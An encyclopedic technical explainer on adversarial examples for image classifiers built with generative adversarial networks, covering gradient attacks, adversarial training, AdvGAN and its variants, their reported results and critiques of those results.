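# Adversarial examples made with generative adversarial networks: whole-image perturbations, inverter-made images and how they differ from patches

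## Adversarial examples, generative adversarial networks and the ways to combine them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err, though a person would still read it correctly. In the best-known kind, an attacker adds a pattern to a photograph that is too faint for people to notice but changes an image classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of them as ostriches.

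A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them, the generator, can produce realistic pictures. Since 2017, researchers have also used GANs to make adversarial examples, because a trained generator needs only one pass per picture, while most other attacks solve a new optimisation problem each time. A generator that has learned what photographs look like can also produce images that are far from any original and still look like photographs.

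The word "adversarial" refers to different things in the two names. In a GAN, the adversary is a second network, present only during training, whereas the adversary behind an adversarial example is a person attacking a finished model.

### What the attacker wants, may change and can see

Here, f is the target model, the classifier or detector under attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example narrowly, as an image x′ that is similar to a given image x but that f labels wrongly. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require only that the input resemble a valid one to a human. The wider definition is necessary for GANs because some GAN methods produce images that have no original to resemble.

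An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. Some targets require much larger changes to the image than others. On handwritten digits, using their best-performing objective, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of length 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong label, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

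Those lengths are Euclidean (L2) and assume that black is 0 and white is 1. The L2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. A norm bound limits one or the other. A digit from MNIST, the standard set of greyscale digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3 and changes every pixel by that much, the change has an L2 size of √(784 × 0.3²) = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. Flipping one pixel from black to white makes a change of size 1 by both measures. The first change is more than eight times as large as the second in L2 but less than a third as large in L-infinity, so a success rate "at 0.3" is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

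The effect of a given limit also depends on the dataset. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and a change of 0.3 per pixel leaves them legible. At 0.5 per pixel, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale. Over 32 × 32 × 3 colour values, that allows an L2 length of at most 1.74. Neither norm accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and earlier work used them.

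Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing of the model at all. A semi-whitebox attack falls between the two and suits trained generators. The attacker needs the target model's internals while training the generator, but afterwards, as *GE-AdvGAN* (2024) points out, the generator can make perturbations for any new image without accessing the target again.

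A black-box attacker who cannot query the target usually builds a surrogate model, attacks that, and hopes the resulting examples also fool the target. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues measured it on MNIST. Examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3 per cent of the time in a network with layers of 100 units, and 6.6 per cent of the time in the opposite direction. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so transfer is more than an effect of general degradation. But it is partial, and it depends on the pair of models and on which one the attacker starts from.

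### The gradient attacks and the defence against them

GAN methods have to justify themselves against simpler attacks that use the target's gradient directly. The oldest of the three usual baselines is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the number that training drives down and that is high when f gets the label y wrong. FGSM takes one step uphill:

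x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. It is based on reasoning about linear models. If a unit sums n pixels with weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε in the right direction moves the sum by εmn. That grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity size stays at ε, so many invisible changes to pixels add up to a large change in the sum. Neural networks turned out to be linear enough for this to work. At ε = 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists a variant that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, which removes the limit on how much any one pixel can change.

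Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the allowed distance of x and iterate

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

where α is a small step and Π clips back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. It is a conjecture from experiments, and they say themselves that isolated worse points could exist.

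The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. In its L2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · h(x′), with h(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ)

The scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The second term stops falling once the score for t exceeds every other score by a margin κ. The attacker can raise κ to make the model more confident in its error. A binary search finds the smallest weight c for which the attack still succeeds, and writing each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) keeps it between 0 and 1. The attack is slow because it searches thoroughly. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of c, whereas FGSM takes a single step. This attack and two related ones succeeded on every image against defensive distillation,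 a defence that had apparently cut attackers' success rate from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Adversarial training has a better record as a defence. The defender attacks the model during training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a nested problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over the training data, and S for the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM for the inner part and reduced their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. This turned out to be a weak test, because networks trained on large FGSM changes overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples gave Mądry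 and colleagues an MNIST network that kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, and a CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent on clean images. These 2017 results explain why later attack papers so often chose adversarially trained models as the hard case.

The training protects only against changes in S. If S contains changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the training offers no guarantee for an image that differs from every original by more than that, or for a scene with a bright sticker in one corner. On MNIST, the accuracy of the PGD-trained network fell sharply soon after the limit passed 0.3. Much of the interest in GAN-made examples comes from this lack of protection outside S.

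### How a GAN learns to make pictures

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the scheme. A generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs a picture G(z). A discriminator D takes a picture and outputs its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. They play a game over one quantity:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

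The first average is over real pictures x and the second is over random vectors z. Training adjusts D to raise the quantity, so that real pictures score near 1 and fakes near 0, and adjusts G to lower it, so that fakes score higher. If G's pictures had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the best D would output ½ for every picture, and the quantity would be −log 4. For any other G, the best D gives a higher value, and the difference is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

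That equilibrium belongs to an idealised game in which G and D can be any functions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that with real networks the usual convergence guarantees fail, and the training procedures are practical methods that have not been proven to find the solution. The original procedure alternates one update of D with one of G. Early in training the fakes are poor and D scores them near 0, which leaves G almost nothing to learn from. If D gives a fake a score of 0.01, for example, the slope of log(1 − D) is about 1 in magnitude, while the slope of log D is 100. In practice it is therefore better to train G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point and gives a much stronger signal. Training can also fail through collapse, where G maps many different vectors to the same picture.

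The Wasserstein GAN changes the measure of distance. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give a small example: two distributions, each spread along a vertical line, with a gap θ between the lines. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value for every gap except zero, so it gives no hint that a smaller gap is an improvement. The earth-mover distance, the least amount of mass times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other, equals the gap and shrinks with it. Its use in training leads to a new game:

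min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

D is now a critic, which can output any number instead of a probability, but its output must never change faster than its input. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this condition by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty, 10 · (‖∇D‖ − 1)², at points on straight lines between real and generated pictures. They then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both the new method and the original GAN loss. At a middling threshold of picture quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the new method, 42 with both, 11 with neither, and none with the original loss alone.

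The vector z is the picture's latent code, and the set of all codes is the latent space. Nearly every possible 28 by 28 grid of grey values is static, and very few look like digits. A generator with a code of, say, 100 numbers can reach at most a 100-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of grids, and training moves that surface closer to the grids that look like digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, the output changed from one digit to a different one, passing through other recognisable digits on the way. This is the basis for the claim in *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) that a GAN's latent space "roughly approximates" the set of natural images.

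A generator only roughly reproduces the set of real pictures. It leaves out some of them and produces others that nobody would mistake for real. The basic GAN loss also contains no labels, so D scores whether a picture looks like a photograph or a digit, but not whether it still shows a 7. If an attacker moves the code far enough, the result may be a good picture of a 1, and a classifier that labels it "1" is correct.

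### Where a generator fits into an attack

A generator can take an image x and output a perturbation G(x) of the same dimensions. The attacker trains the generator with a loss that falls when the target model f makes errors, then gives f the altered image x + G(x). AdvGAN, from *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), adds a discriminator that compares the altered images with real ones. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) also uses trained generators to make universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that cause errors on most images. *GE-AdvGAN* alters the gradients in AdvGAN's training so that the adversarial examples transfer better to other models.

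An attacker can also keep the weights of a generator G fixed and search for a latent code that G turns into a whole new image that the classifier f gets wrong. To start from a given photograph x, the attacker needs its code, which an ordinary GAN does not supply. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore adds an inverter I, a network trained to map images back to codes. The attack then tries images G(I(x) + δ) for random shifts δ of growing length until the classifier's output changes. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) does not start from a photograph. Its generator takes a code z and a class y, and the attack searches for a z at which f assigns G(z, y) to a class other than y.

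Finally, a generator G can turn a latent code z into a patch, a visible picture that covers one region of a scene x and leaves every other pixel unchanged. With a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the target model receives (1 − m) · x + m · G(z). No norm bound applies inside the region, and the generator is used to make the patch look like an ordinary picture of something. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a method by Hu and colleagues (2021) that starts from a random code and improves it by gradient steps through an object detector, a model that finds and labels the things in a scene. *Patch of Invisibility* replaces the detector's gradients with an evolution strategy, which tries many codes and shifts towards those that score best.

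## AdvGAN: a generator trained to perturb the whole image

Chaowei Xiao, Bo Li and four colleagues introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, and later researchers have often used it as a baseline. The first research question in *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), for example, is how the new method's success rate compares with AdvGAN's.

Baluja and Fischer also trained networks to perturb pictures in 2017. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Baluja and Fischer's loss weighed the size of the change against the classifier's answer. Xiao and colleagues worked independently and included a discriminator, so their loss also depends on whether the altered picture looks real.

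### The loss and its three terms

In each training step, the attacker feeds the altered picture x + G(x) to two networks. The discriminator D scores how much it resembles an unaltered picture, and the target model f classifies it. The attacker combines both results into one loss and uses its gradient to update G. The attacker also updates D, so that it can still distinguish altered pictures from unaltered ones as G improves, but leaves f unchanged. Training requires access to the internals of f because the gradient has to pass through f to reach G.

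The full loss is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β are weights. The fooling term, L_adv, is low when f gives the altered picture the target label t. Xiao and colleagues first write it as an ordinary classification loss for the label t, but in their experiments they used the Carlini-Wagner objective with the margin κ at zero:

L_adv = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, 0)

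The GAN term is the usual game between generator and discriminator, except that the fakes are altered versions of real pictures:

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

An ordinary discriminator ignores labels, so Xiao and colleagues draw the real pictures from the original class, which should keep an altered 7 close to other 7s. They also replace the logarithms in the GAN loss with least-squares terms, which makes training more stable. The discriminator D learns to output 1 for real pictures and 0 for altered ones, and the generator's term becomes (D(x + G(x)) − 1)².

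The last term limits the size of the change:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

AdvGAN's hinge loss is zero as long as the L2 length of the perturbation stays below a chosen limit c, and above that limit it grows with the excess.

This example computes the loss for one picture, using invented numbers. Suppose x is a 7 and the attacker wants f to label it 3. For the altered picture, f gives the label 7 a score of 6.0, the label 1 a score of 5.2 and the label 3 a score of 4.5. The fooling term is the gap between the top score and the target's score, 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. The discriminator's output is 0.3, so the GAN term is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The perturbation has a length of 2.4 and c is 2.0, so the hinge is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4. With α and β both at 1, the loss is 1.5 + 0.49 + 0.4 = 2.39.

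Most of that loss comes from the fooling term, so training will mainly raise the score for 3. Once 3 has the highest score, the fooling term is zero, and the loss can fall further only if the picture looks more real or the excess length shrinks. What training prioritizes depends heavily on the weights. If β were 10, the hinge would contribute 4.0, and G could lower the loss more by shrinking the perturbation than by fooling f. Xiao and colleagues do not give their values of α, β or c.

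For an untargeted attack, the fooling term compares the true label y with its closest rival:

L_adv = max(score of y − highest score of any other label, 0)

In the example, this is 6.0 − 5.2 = 0.8 instead of 1.5, because an answer of "1" now also counts as a success. Wiyatno and colleagues give the same pair of formulas for another attack, using log probabilities instead of raw scores. The difference between two labels is the same either way, because the factor that turns scores into probabilities cancels out. Xiao and colleagues mention the untargeted version but focus on targeted attacks.

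A targeted attack needs a new generator for each target label, because G receives only x and the attacker sets t in the loss before training starts. Wiyatno and colleagues point out the same restriction in Baluja and Fischer's networks.

### The L2 penalty and the L-infinity tests

The hinge penalises the L2 length of the change, but Xiao and colleagues ran their tests under L-infinity limits of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. On an MNIST digit, changing every pixel by about 0.07 gives an L2 length of 2.0, and so does flipping four pixels from black to white. The hinge therefore treats the two changes the same, although the first is well within the 0.3 limit and the second breaks it.

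Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they enforced the L-infinity limit. If they clipped each pixel change to 0.3, the four-pixel perturbation would shrink from a length of 2.0 to 0.6 and might no longer fool the classifier. A hinge with a small c would heavily penalise a perturbation that used the whole L-infinity allowance, which would have a length of 8.4. The generator therefore trains for a slightly different task from the one it is tested on, and it might well have scored higher with a loss that matched the tests.

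The choice of norm also affects how strong a defended network appears. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples overfits to the L-infinity norm and is highly susceptible to L2 perturbations. An attacker limited in total L2 distance but not per pixel could probably do more damage to that network than the AdvGAN results under an L-infinity limit suggest.

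### What each term contributes

Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on MNIST with three losses, all under the limit of 0.3, to find out what the loss terms contribute. The attack succeeded 86.2 per cent of the time with the fooling term and a plain L2 penalty, a combination close to Baluja and Fischer's loss. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised the success rate to 91.1 per cent, and adding the GAN term raised it to 98.3 per cent.

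The hinge helps because it lets the generator use any perturbation with an L2 norm up to c without penalty. A plain L2 penalty keeps pushing the perturbation towards zero even when it is already small enough.

The gain from the discriminator is more surprising, because requiring pictures to look real ought to make fooling f harder. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN may succeed because its examples lie closer to real pictures, but they do not test this. The extra term may also just make training more stable. Xiao and colleagues report a single figure for each loss, without repeated runs, and do not say whether they tuned the weights separately for each loss. A smaller weight on the plain L2 penalty, for example, might have closed part of the gap.

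### Attacking a black-box model through a copy

All of this requires gradients from the target. For a black-box target b, Xiao and colleagues train a surrogate model f to reproduce the outputs of b, which is called distillation, and then attack f. They tried two ways of distilling b.

In static distillation, the attacker collects pictures that are not in b's training set, records b's output for each, and trains f to match:

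minimise over f: E[H(f(x), b(x))]

Here H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two models give the same probabilities. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against f as if f were the target. This can fail because f was trained to match b only on ordinary pictures. The generator produces unusual ones, so many of the errors it finds in f may not exist in b.

Dynamic distillation alternates between the two jobs. In each round the attacker

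1. keeps f fixed and updates G and D with the usual loss;
2. keeps G fixed, sends the altered pictures x + G(x) to b, and updates f so that it matches b on both the clean and the altered pictures.

The second step minimises

E[H(f(x), b(x))] + E[H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x)))]

If a perturbation causes an error in f but not in b, training f on b's outputs corrects that error, and the generator has to produce a different perturbation in the next round.

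*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* gives results for three MNIST classifiers, labelled A, B and C, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers. All figures are percentages:

| Target model | Accuracy on clean images | Semi-whitebox success | Black-box success, dynamic | Black-box success, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 30.7 |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2 | 97.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 |
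| MNIST, model C | 99.1 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 81.8 | 13.3 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, dynamic distillation raised the success rate from 10.3 to 78.5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues summarise the table as showing success rates of over 90 per cent on MNIST and over 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 and 10 per cent for static distillation. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the ResNet figure is below 80 per cent and 30 per cent is the lowest of three very different static results on MNIST.

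Static distillation worked best against model C, with a success rate of 87.3 per cent, because the surrogate had the same architecture. Against model A, the rate was only 30.7 per cent. An attacker who guesses the target's architecture therefore gets most of the benefit from a static copy, while dynamic distillation raises the success rate to between 90 and 94 per cent against all three models. For an attacker who knows nothing about the target, that consistency probably matters more than the higher average.

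Xiao and colleagues say that their black-box attack does not depend on transfer. This seems too strong, because the generator still trains on the gradients of f, and the resulting pictures still have to work on b. The queries make f a much better stand-in for b on these altered pictures. However, every round sends new ones to the target, and the paper doesn't give the number of queries an attack needs. A service that limited or monitored its queries could be much harder to attack this way.

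### Speed, larger pictures and human judges

A trained AdvGAN generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds and the Carlini-Wagner attack more than three hours. FGSM is slower than AdvGAN because it runs the target model forwards and backwards for each picture, while AdvGAN only runs the generator forwards.

These times leave out the generator's training, for which Xiao and colleagues give no figure. If training took an hour, the generator would make up for it within about 330 pictures compared with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needs more than 10.8 seconds per picture. Compared with FGSM, it would take more than 60 million pictures. PGD with 40 steps should take roughly 40 times as long as FGSM, or 2.4 seconds per thousand pictures, so the generator would need about 1.5 million pictures to catch up. An attacker who wants several target labels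 has to repeat the training for each one. Speed is a good reason to prefer AdvGAN to slow optimisation, but the case for it over FGSM and PGD has to rest mostly on success rates.

Adversarial training is one use that requires attacks on millions of pictures. Xiao and colleagues suggested AdvGAN for this purpose but did not try it. Because the defended model changes throughout its training, the generator would have to keep training alongside it, which would reduce its speed advantage.

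They also tested the attack on larger pictures, using 100 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The classifier was Inception-v3, which is built for ordinary colour photographs. Each picture had a random wrong label as its target, and the limit was 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale if pixels run from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on all 100, which is good evidence for a true rate of at least about 97 per cent. But Inception-v3 had no defence, and the paper does not specify which photographs the generator trained on or how it handled a different target for each picture.

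Human judges compared the same 100 pairs of original and altered photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a pair for two seconds and then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic picture. Fifty workers made 500 choices and picked the AdvGAN picture 49.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. If the choices were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 45 to 54 per cent, which rules out a large loss of realism but not a small one.

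Wiyatno and colleagues read this result as showing that people cannot distinguish AdvGAN's examples from real images, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the study supports. The workers judged which picture looked more realistic, but were not asked to spot the altered picture or name the object in it. The study also did not compare AdvGAN with another attack. At 0.01 per pixel, FGSM or PGD examples might have done just as well, so the result is weak evidence that the discriminator makes pictures more realistic. The result does not cover the MNIST digits, where the limit was 30 times as large and Xiao and colleagues say the perturbation somewhat highlights the original digit.

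### How well AdvGAN does against defences

Xiao and colleagues claim that AdvGAN beats other attacks on models with state-of-the-art defences. They tested three kinds of adversarial training. The first uses FGSM examples made against the model itself. The second, ensemble adversarial training, adds FGSM examples made against other models. The third uses PGD examples, following Mądry and colleagues.

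The attacker in these tests does not know about the defence. The generator trains against an undefended model, and the experimenters then test its examples on a defended model with the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-whitebox, but the tests in effect measure how well the examples transfer from the undefended model to the defended one. They acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model and argue that an attack which still succeeds must be robust.

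AdvGAN's success rates across all fifteen combinations of model and defence lie between 5.6 and 29.5 per cent. Here are the results for the models trained on PGD examples, as percentages:

| Target model | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4 | 2.96 | 5.6 |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 29.47 |
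| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 14.9 | 13.90 | 20.75 |

AdvGAN has the highest success rate in fourteen of the fifteen combinations. The exception is model B with PGD training, where FGSM reached 9.0 per cent and AdvGAN 6.6. The paper's text nevertheless claims a higher rate for AdvGAN throughout. AdvGAN's advantage is large on model C and modest elsewhere. The defences still work well. AdvGAN succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time on every undefended model, but it failed on at least 70 per cent of pictures when the model had a defence that the attacker did not plan for.

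Even these rates may include errors that the attack did not cause. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network mislabels 12.7 per cent of unaltered pictures. Xiao and colleagues do not report their defended models' accuracy on unaltered pictures, and it is unclear whether they count any wrong label as a success or only the one the attacker chose. If any wrong label counts, more than half of the 20.75 per cent success rate on the Wide ResNet could be ordinary mistakes.

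The Carlini-Wagner attack is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. With the margin κ at zero, it stops pushing an example further once the undefended model misclassifies it, and an example that has barely crossed one model's boundary has little chance of crossing another's. AdvGAN used the same κ, but its hinge loss penalizes only changes larger than c, so it isn't pushed to make them any smaller than that. A larger margin for the Carlini-Wagner attack would have made the comparison fairer.

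An attacker who knows about the defence can do much better. Under the same limit of 8, PGD with full access to Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network raised the network's error rate to 54.2 per cent. AdvGAN's success rate was 20.75 per cent against the PGD-trained version of Xiao and colleagues' Wide ResNet, which they based on code published by Mądry's group. The two networks may differ in their training, but access to the defended model appears to matter more than the choice between AdvGAN, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner.

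In the black-box version of the test, AdvGAN reached 10.3 to 12.2 per cent on defended MNIST models, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 per cent for the other two attacks. The comparison is uneven because AdvGAN could query its target, model B, during distillation, while the other attacks used examples made on model A without any queries. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN beat FGSM by only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

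On MNIST, black-box AdvGAN unexpectedly did better than the semi-whitebox version against defended versions of model B. The semi-whitebox version succeeded only 5.8 to 7.2 per cent of the time, despite having full access to the undefended model B. Perhaps a generator that trains against a constantly changing surrogate finds weaknesses that more models share, or the surrogate's architecture, model C, may happen to yield examples that transfer well. On CIFAR-10 the semi-whitebox version was slightly better, as one would expect.

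### The MNIST challenge

The paper's best-known result comes from a public contest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited researchers to attack an MNIST network trained on PGD examples. They published the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Each entry's score was the network's accuracy on the altered digits, so a lower score meant a better attack.

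The abstract of *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports first place "with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread. The network still labelled 92.76 per cent of AdvGAN's digits correctly, so the attack caused errors on 7.24 per cent. The runner-up, a PGD attack on three copies of the network that its author had trained, left an accuracy of 93.54 per cent, or 78 more correct digits out of 10,000.

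Xiao and colleagues also report a white-box result against a second network, whose weights were public. AdvGAN reduced that network's accuracy to 88.93 per cent, compared with 91.69 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 93.66 for PGD and 95.23 for FGSM. The attacker had full access to the defended model, which partly addresses the objection about unaware attackers. Even with that access, AdvGAN caused errors on only 11.07 per cent of digits.

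AdvGAN's result was still strong for the time, though its lead over PGD depends on how thoroughly one runs PGD. After the contest, Mądry and colleagues released the secret weights and opened a white-box leaderboard. A single run of 100-step PGD left that network with 92.52 per cent accuracy, and 50 random restarts lowered it to 89.62. The PGD figure in the AdvGAN paper looks much closer to the single-run result. Later attacks by other researchers lowered accuracy to 88.85 per cent in May 2018 and 88.00 in 2021. The public and secret networks have different weights, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. On this evidence, a well-trained generator is about as strong as a very thorough gradient attack.

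Wiyatno and colleagues also criticise AdvGAN's experiments for using only FGSM adversaries in adversarial training, which they say means the results may not carry over to stronger defences. This is incorrect, since five of the fifteen rows in the AdvGAN paper's table are for models trained with Mądry and colleagues' iterative method. Wiyatno and colleagues themselves list PGD adversarial training among AdvGAN's tests just before making the criticism. A narrower complaint would be correct, because two of the three defences relied on FGSM examples, and PGD appears as a rival attack only in the MNIST challenge.

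### AdvGAN++ and other variants

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) changed the generator's input to include the target classifier's latent features, the compressed description of a picture held in the classifier's later layers. It did so because earlier work had found these features more vulnerable to adversarial changes than the pixels. The generator takes the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, φ(x), and random noise z. It produces the complete adversarial picture, x′ = G(z, φ(x)), whereas AdvGAN's generator produces a perturbation to add to x.

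The loss again has three parts: a GAN term, the probability that the target assigns to the true label of x′, and the L2 distance between x and x′. The attack is untargeted because it only lowers the probability of the true label. Unlike AdvGAN's distance term, which penalizes only perturbations larger than c, this one penalizes any difference between the images. It must also train the generator to reconstruct the image, because the generator receives only the image's features and not its pixels.

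Mangla and colleagues argue that this saves time because the generator no longer needs its own layers to encode the picture, but they report no timings. They also do not discuss the drawback that AdvGAN++ still needs most of the target model after training, to compute φ(x) for each new picture, whereas AdvGAN can discard the target once trained.

On undefended models, AdvGAN++ succeeded on 98.4 per cent of pictures for MNIST model C, 97.2 per cent for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 99.92 per cent for the Wide ResNet. Mangla and colleagues compare the MNIST figure with 97.9 per cent for AdvGAN, but that is AdvGAN's result for model A. Its result for model C was 98.3 per cent, 0.1 percentage points below that of AdvGAN++.

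Their comparison under defences has a similar mistake. They give AdvGAN's results for ensemble training under the heading of iterative training, and the reverse. With AdvGAN's figures in the right places, the success rates in per cent are:

| Target model and training | AdvGAN | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST model C, FGSM | 18.7 | 20.02 |
| MNIST model C, iterative | 12.6 | 27.31 |
| MNIST model C, ensemble | 13.5 | 28.01 |
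| ResNet-32, FGSM | 16.03 | 29.36 |
| ResNet-32, iterative | 29.47 | 32.34 |
| ResNet-32, ensemble | 14.32 | 34.74 |
| Wide ResNet-34, FGSM | 14.26 | 26.12 |
| Wide ResNet-34, iterative | 20.75 | 43.2 |
| Wide ResNet-34, ensemble | 13.94 | 23.54 |

AdvGAN++ still leads in every row, but its lead on the iteratively trained ResNet shrinks from 18 points to less than 3. Mangla and colleagues may have mislabelled their own rows in the same way, in which case their original pairing was right and only the headings were wrong.

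A bigger problem is that AdvGAN's generators aimed for a chosen label, while AdvGAN++ counted any misclassification as a success. Mangla and colleagues also state no limit on the perturbation in their tests, whereas AdvGAN had to stay within 0.3 or 8/255. A larger perturbation would raise the success rate with or without latent features, so it is hard to tell whether AdvGAN++ is a better attack or just a less restricted one. The same doubt applies to their transfer results. Examples made on the Wide ResNet fooled the ResNet 89.4 per cent of the time, and examples made on the ResNet fooled the Wide ResNet 48.22 per cent of the time. On MNIST, examples made on model C fooled model B 20.24 per cent of the time.

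Later attacks have little room to improve on AdvGAN against undefended models. *AI-GAN* (2020) reports average targeted success rates of 99.14 and 98.50 per cent on two MNIST models and describes its attack as better than AdvGAN in most cases. On CIFAR-10, the attack averaged 95.39 per cent on a ResNet-32, just above AdvGAN's published 94.7, and 95.84 per cent on a Wide ResNet, below AdvGAN's 99.3. GE-AdvGAN and PAR-AdvGAN focus on transfer to other models, where there is more room for improvement.

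The basic design also works for targets other than classifiers. *SEBA* (2025) applies it to agents that choose their actions from images and learn from rewards. The generator adds a bounded change to each image s that the agent receives, and a discriminator compares the altered images with clean ones. In place of a classifier's scores, the loss uses a shadow critic, a separate network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect:

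L_G = average of [−log D(s′) + λ · Q(s′, a)]

Here s′ is the altered image, a is the action the agent takes in response, Q is the critic's estimate of the expected reward, and λ is a weight. The loss falls when s′ looks real and the expected reward is low. The gradient passes through the critic, so the attacker does not need access to the agent's internals.

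## Generators for universal and untargeted perturbations

AdvGAN produces a different perturbation for every picture. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on most pictures, so the attacker computes it once and does not need to see the pictures beforehand. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used an iterative procedure to find such patterns for six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Over the next two years, several groups trained generators to produce universal perturbations.

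### The iterative method

The procedure looks for a perturbation v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ limits the size of v, and δ is the largest share of images whose labels may stay unchanged. The probability P is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. It differs slightly from an attack success rate because it compares the new label with the old one instead of the correct one. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that the fooling rate can rise when the perturbation turns a wrong label into the right one.

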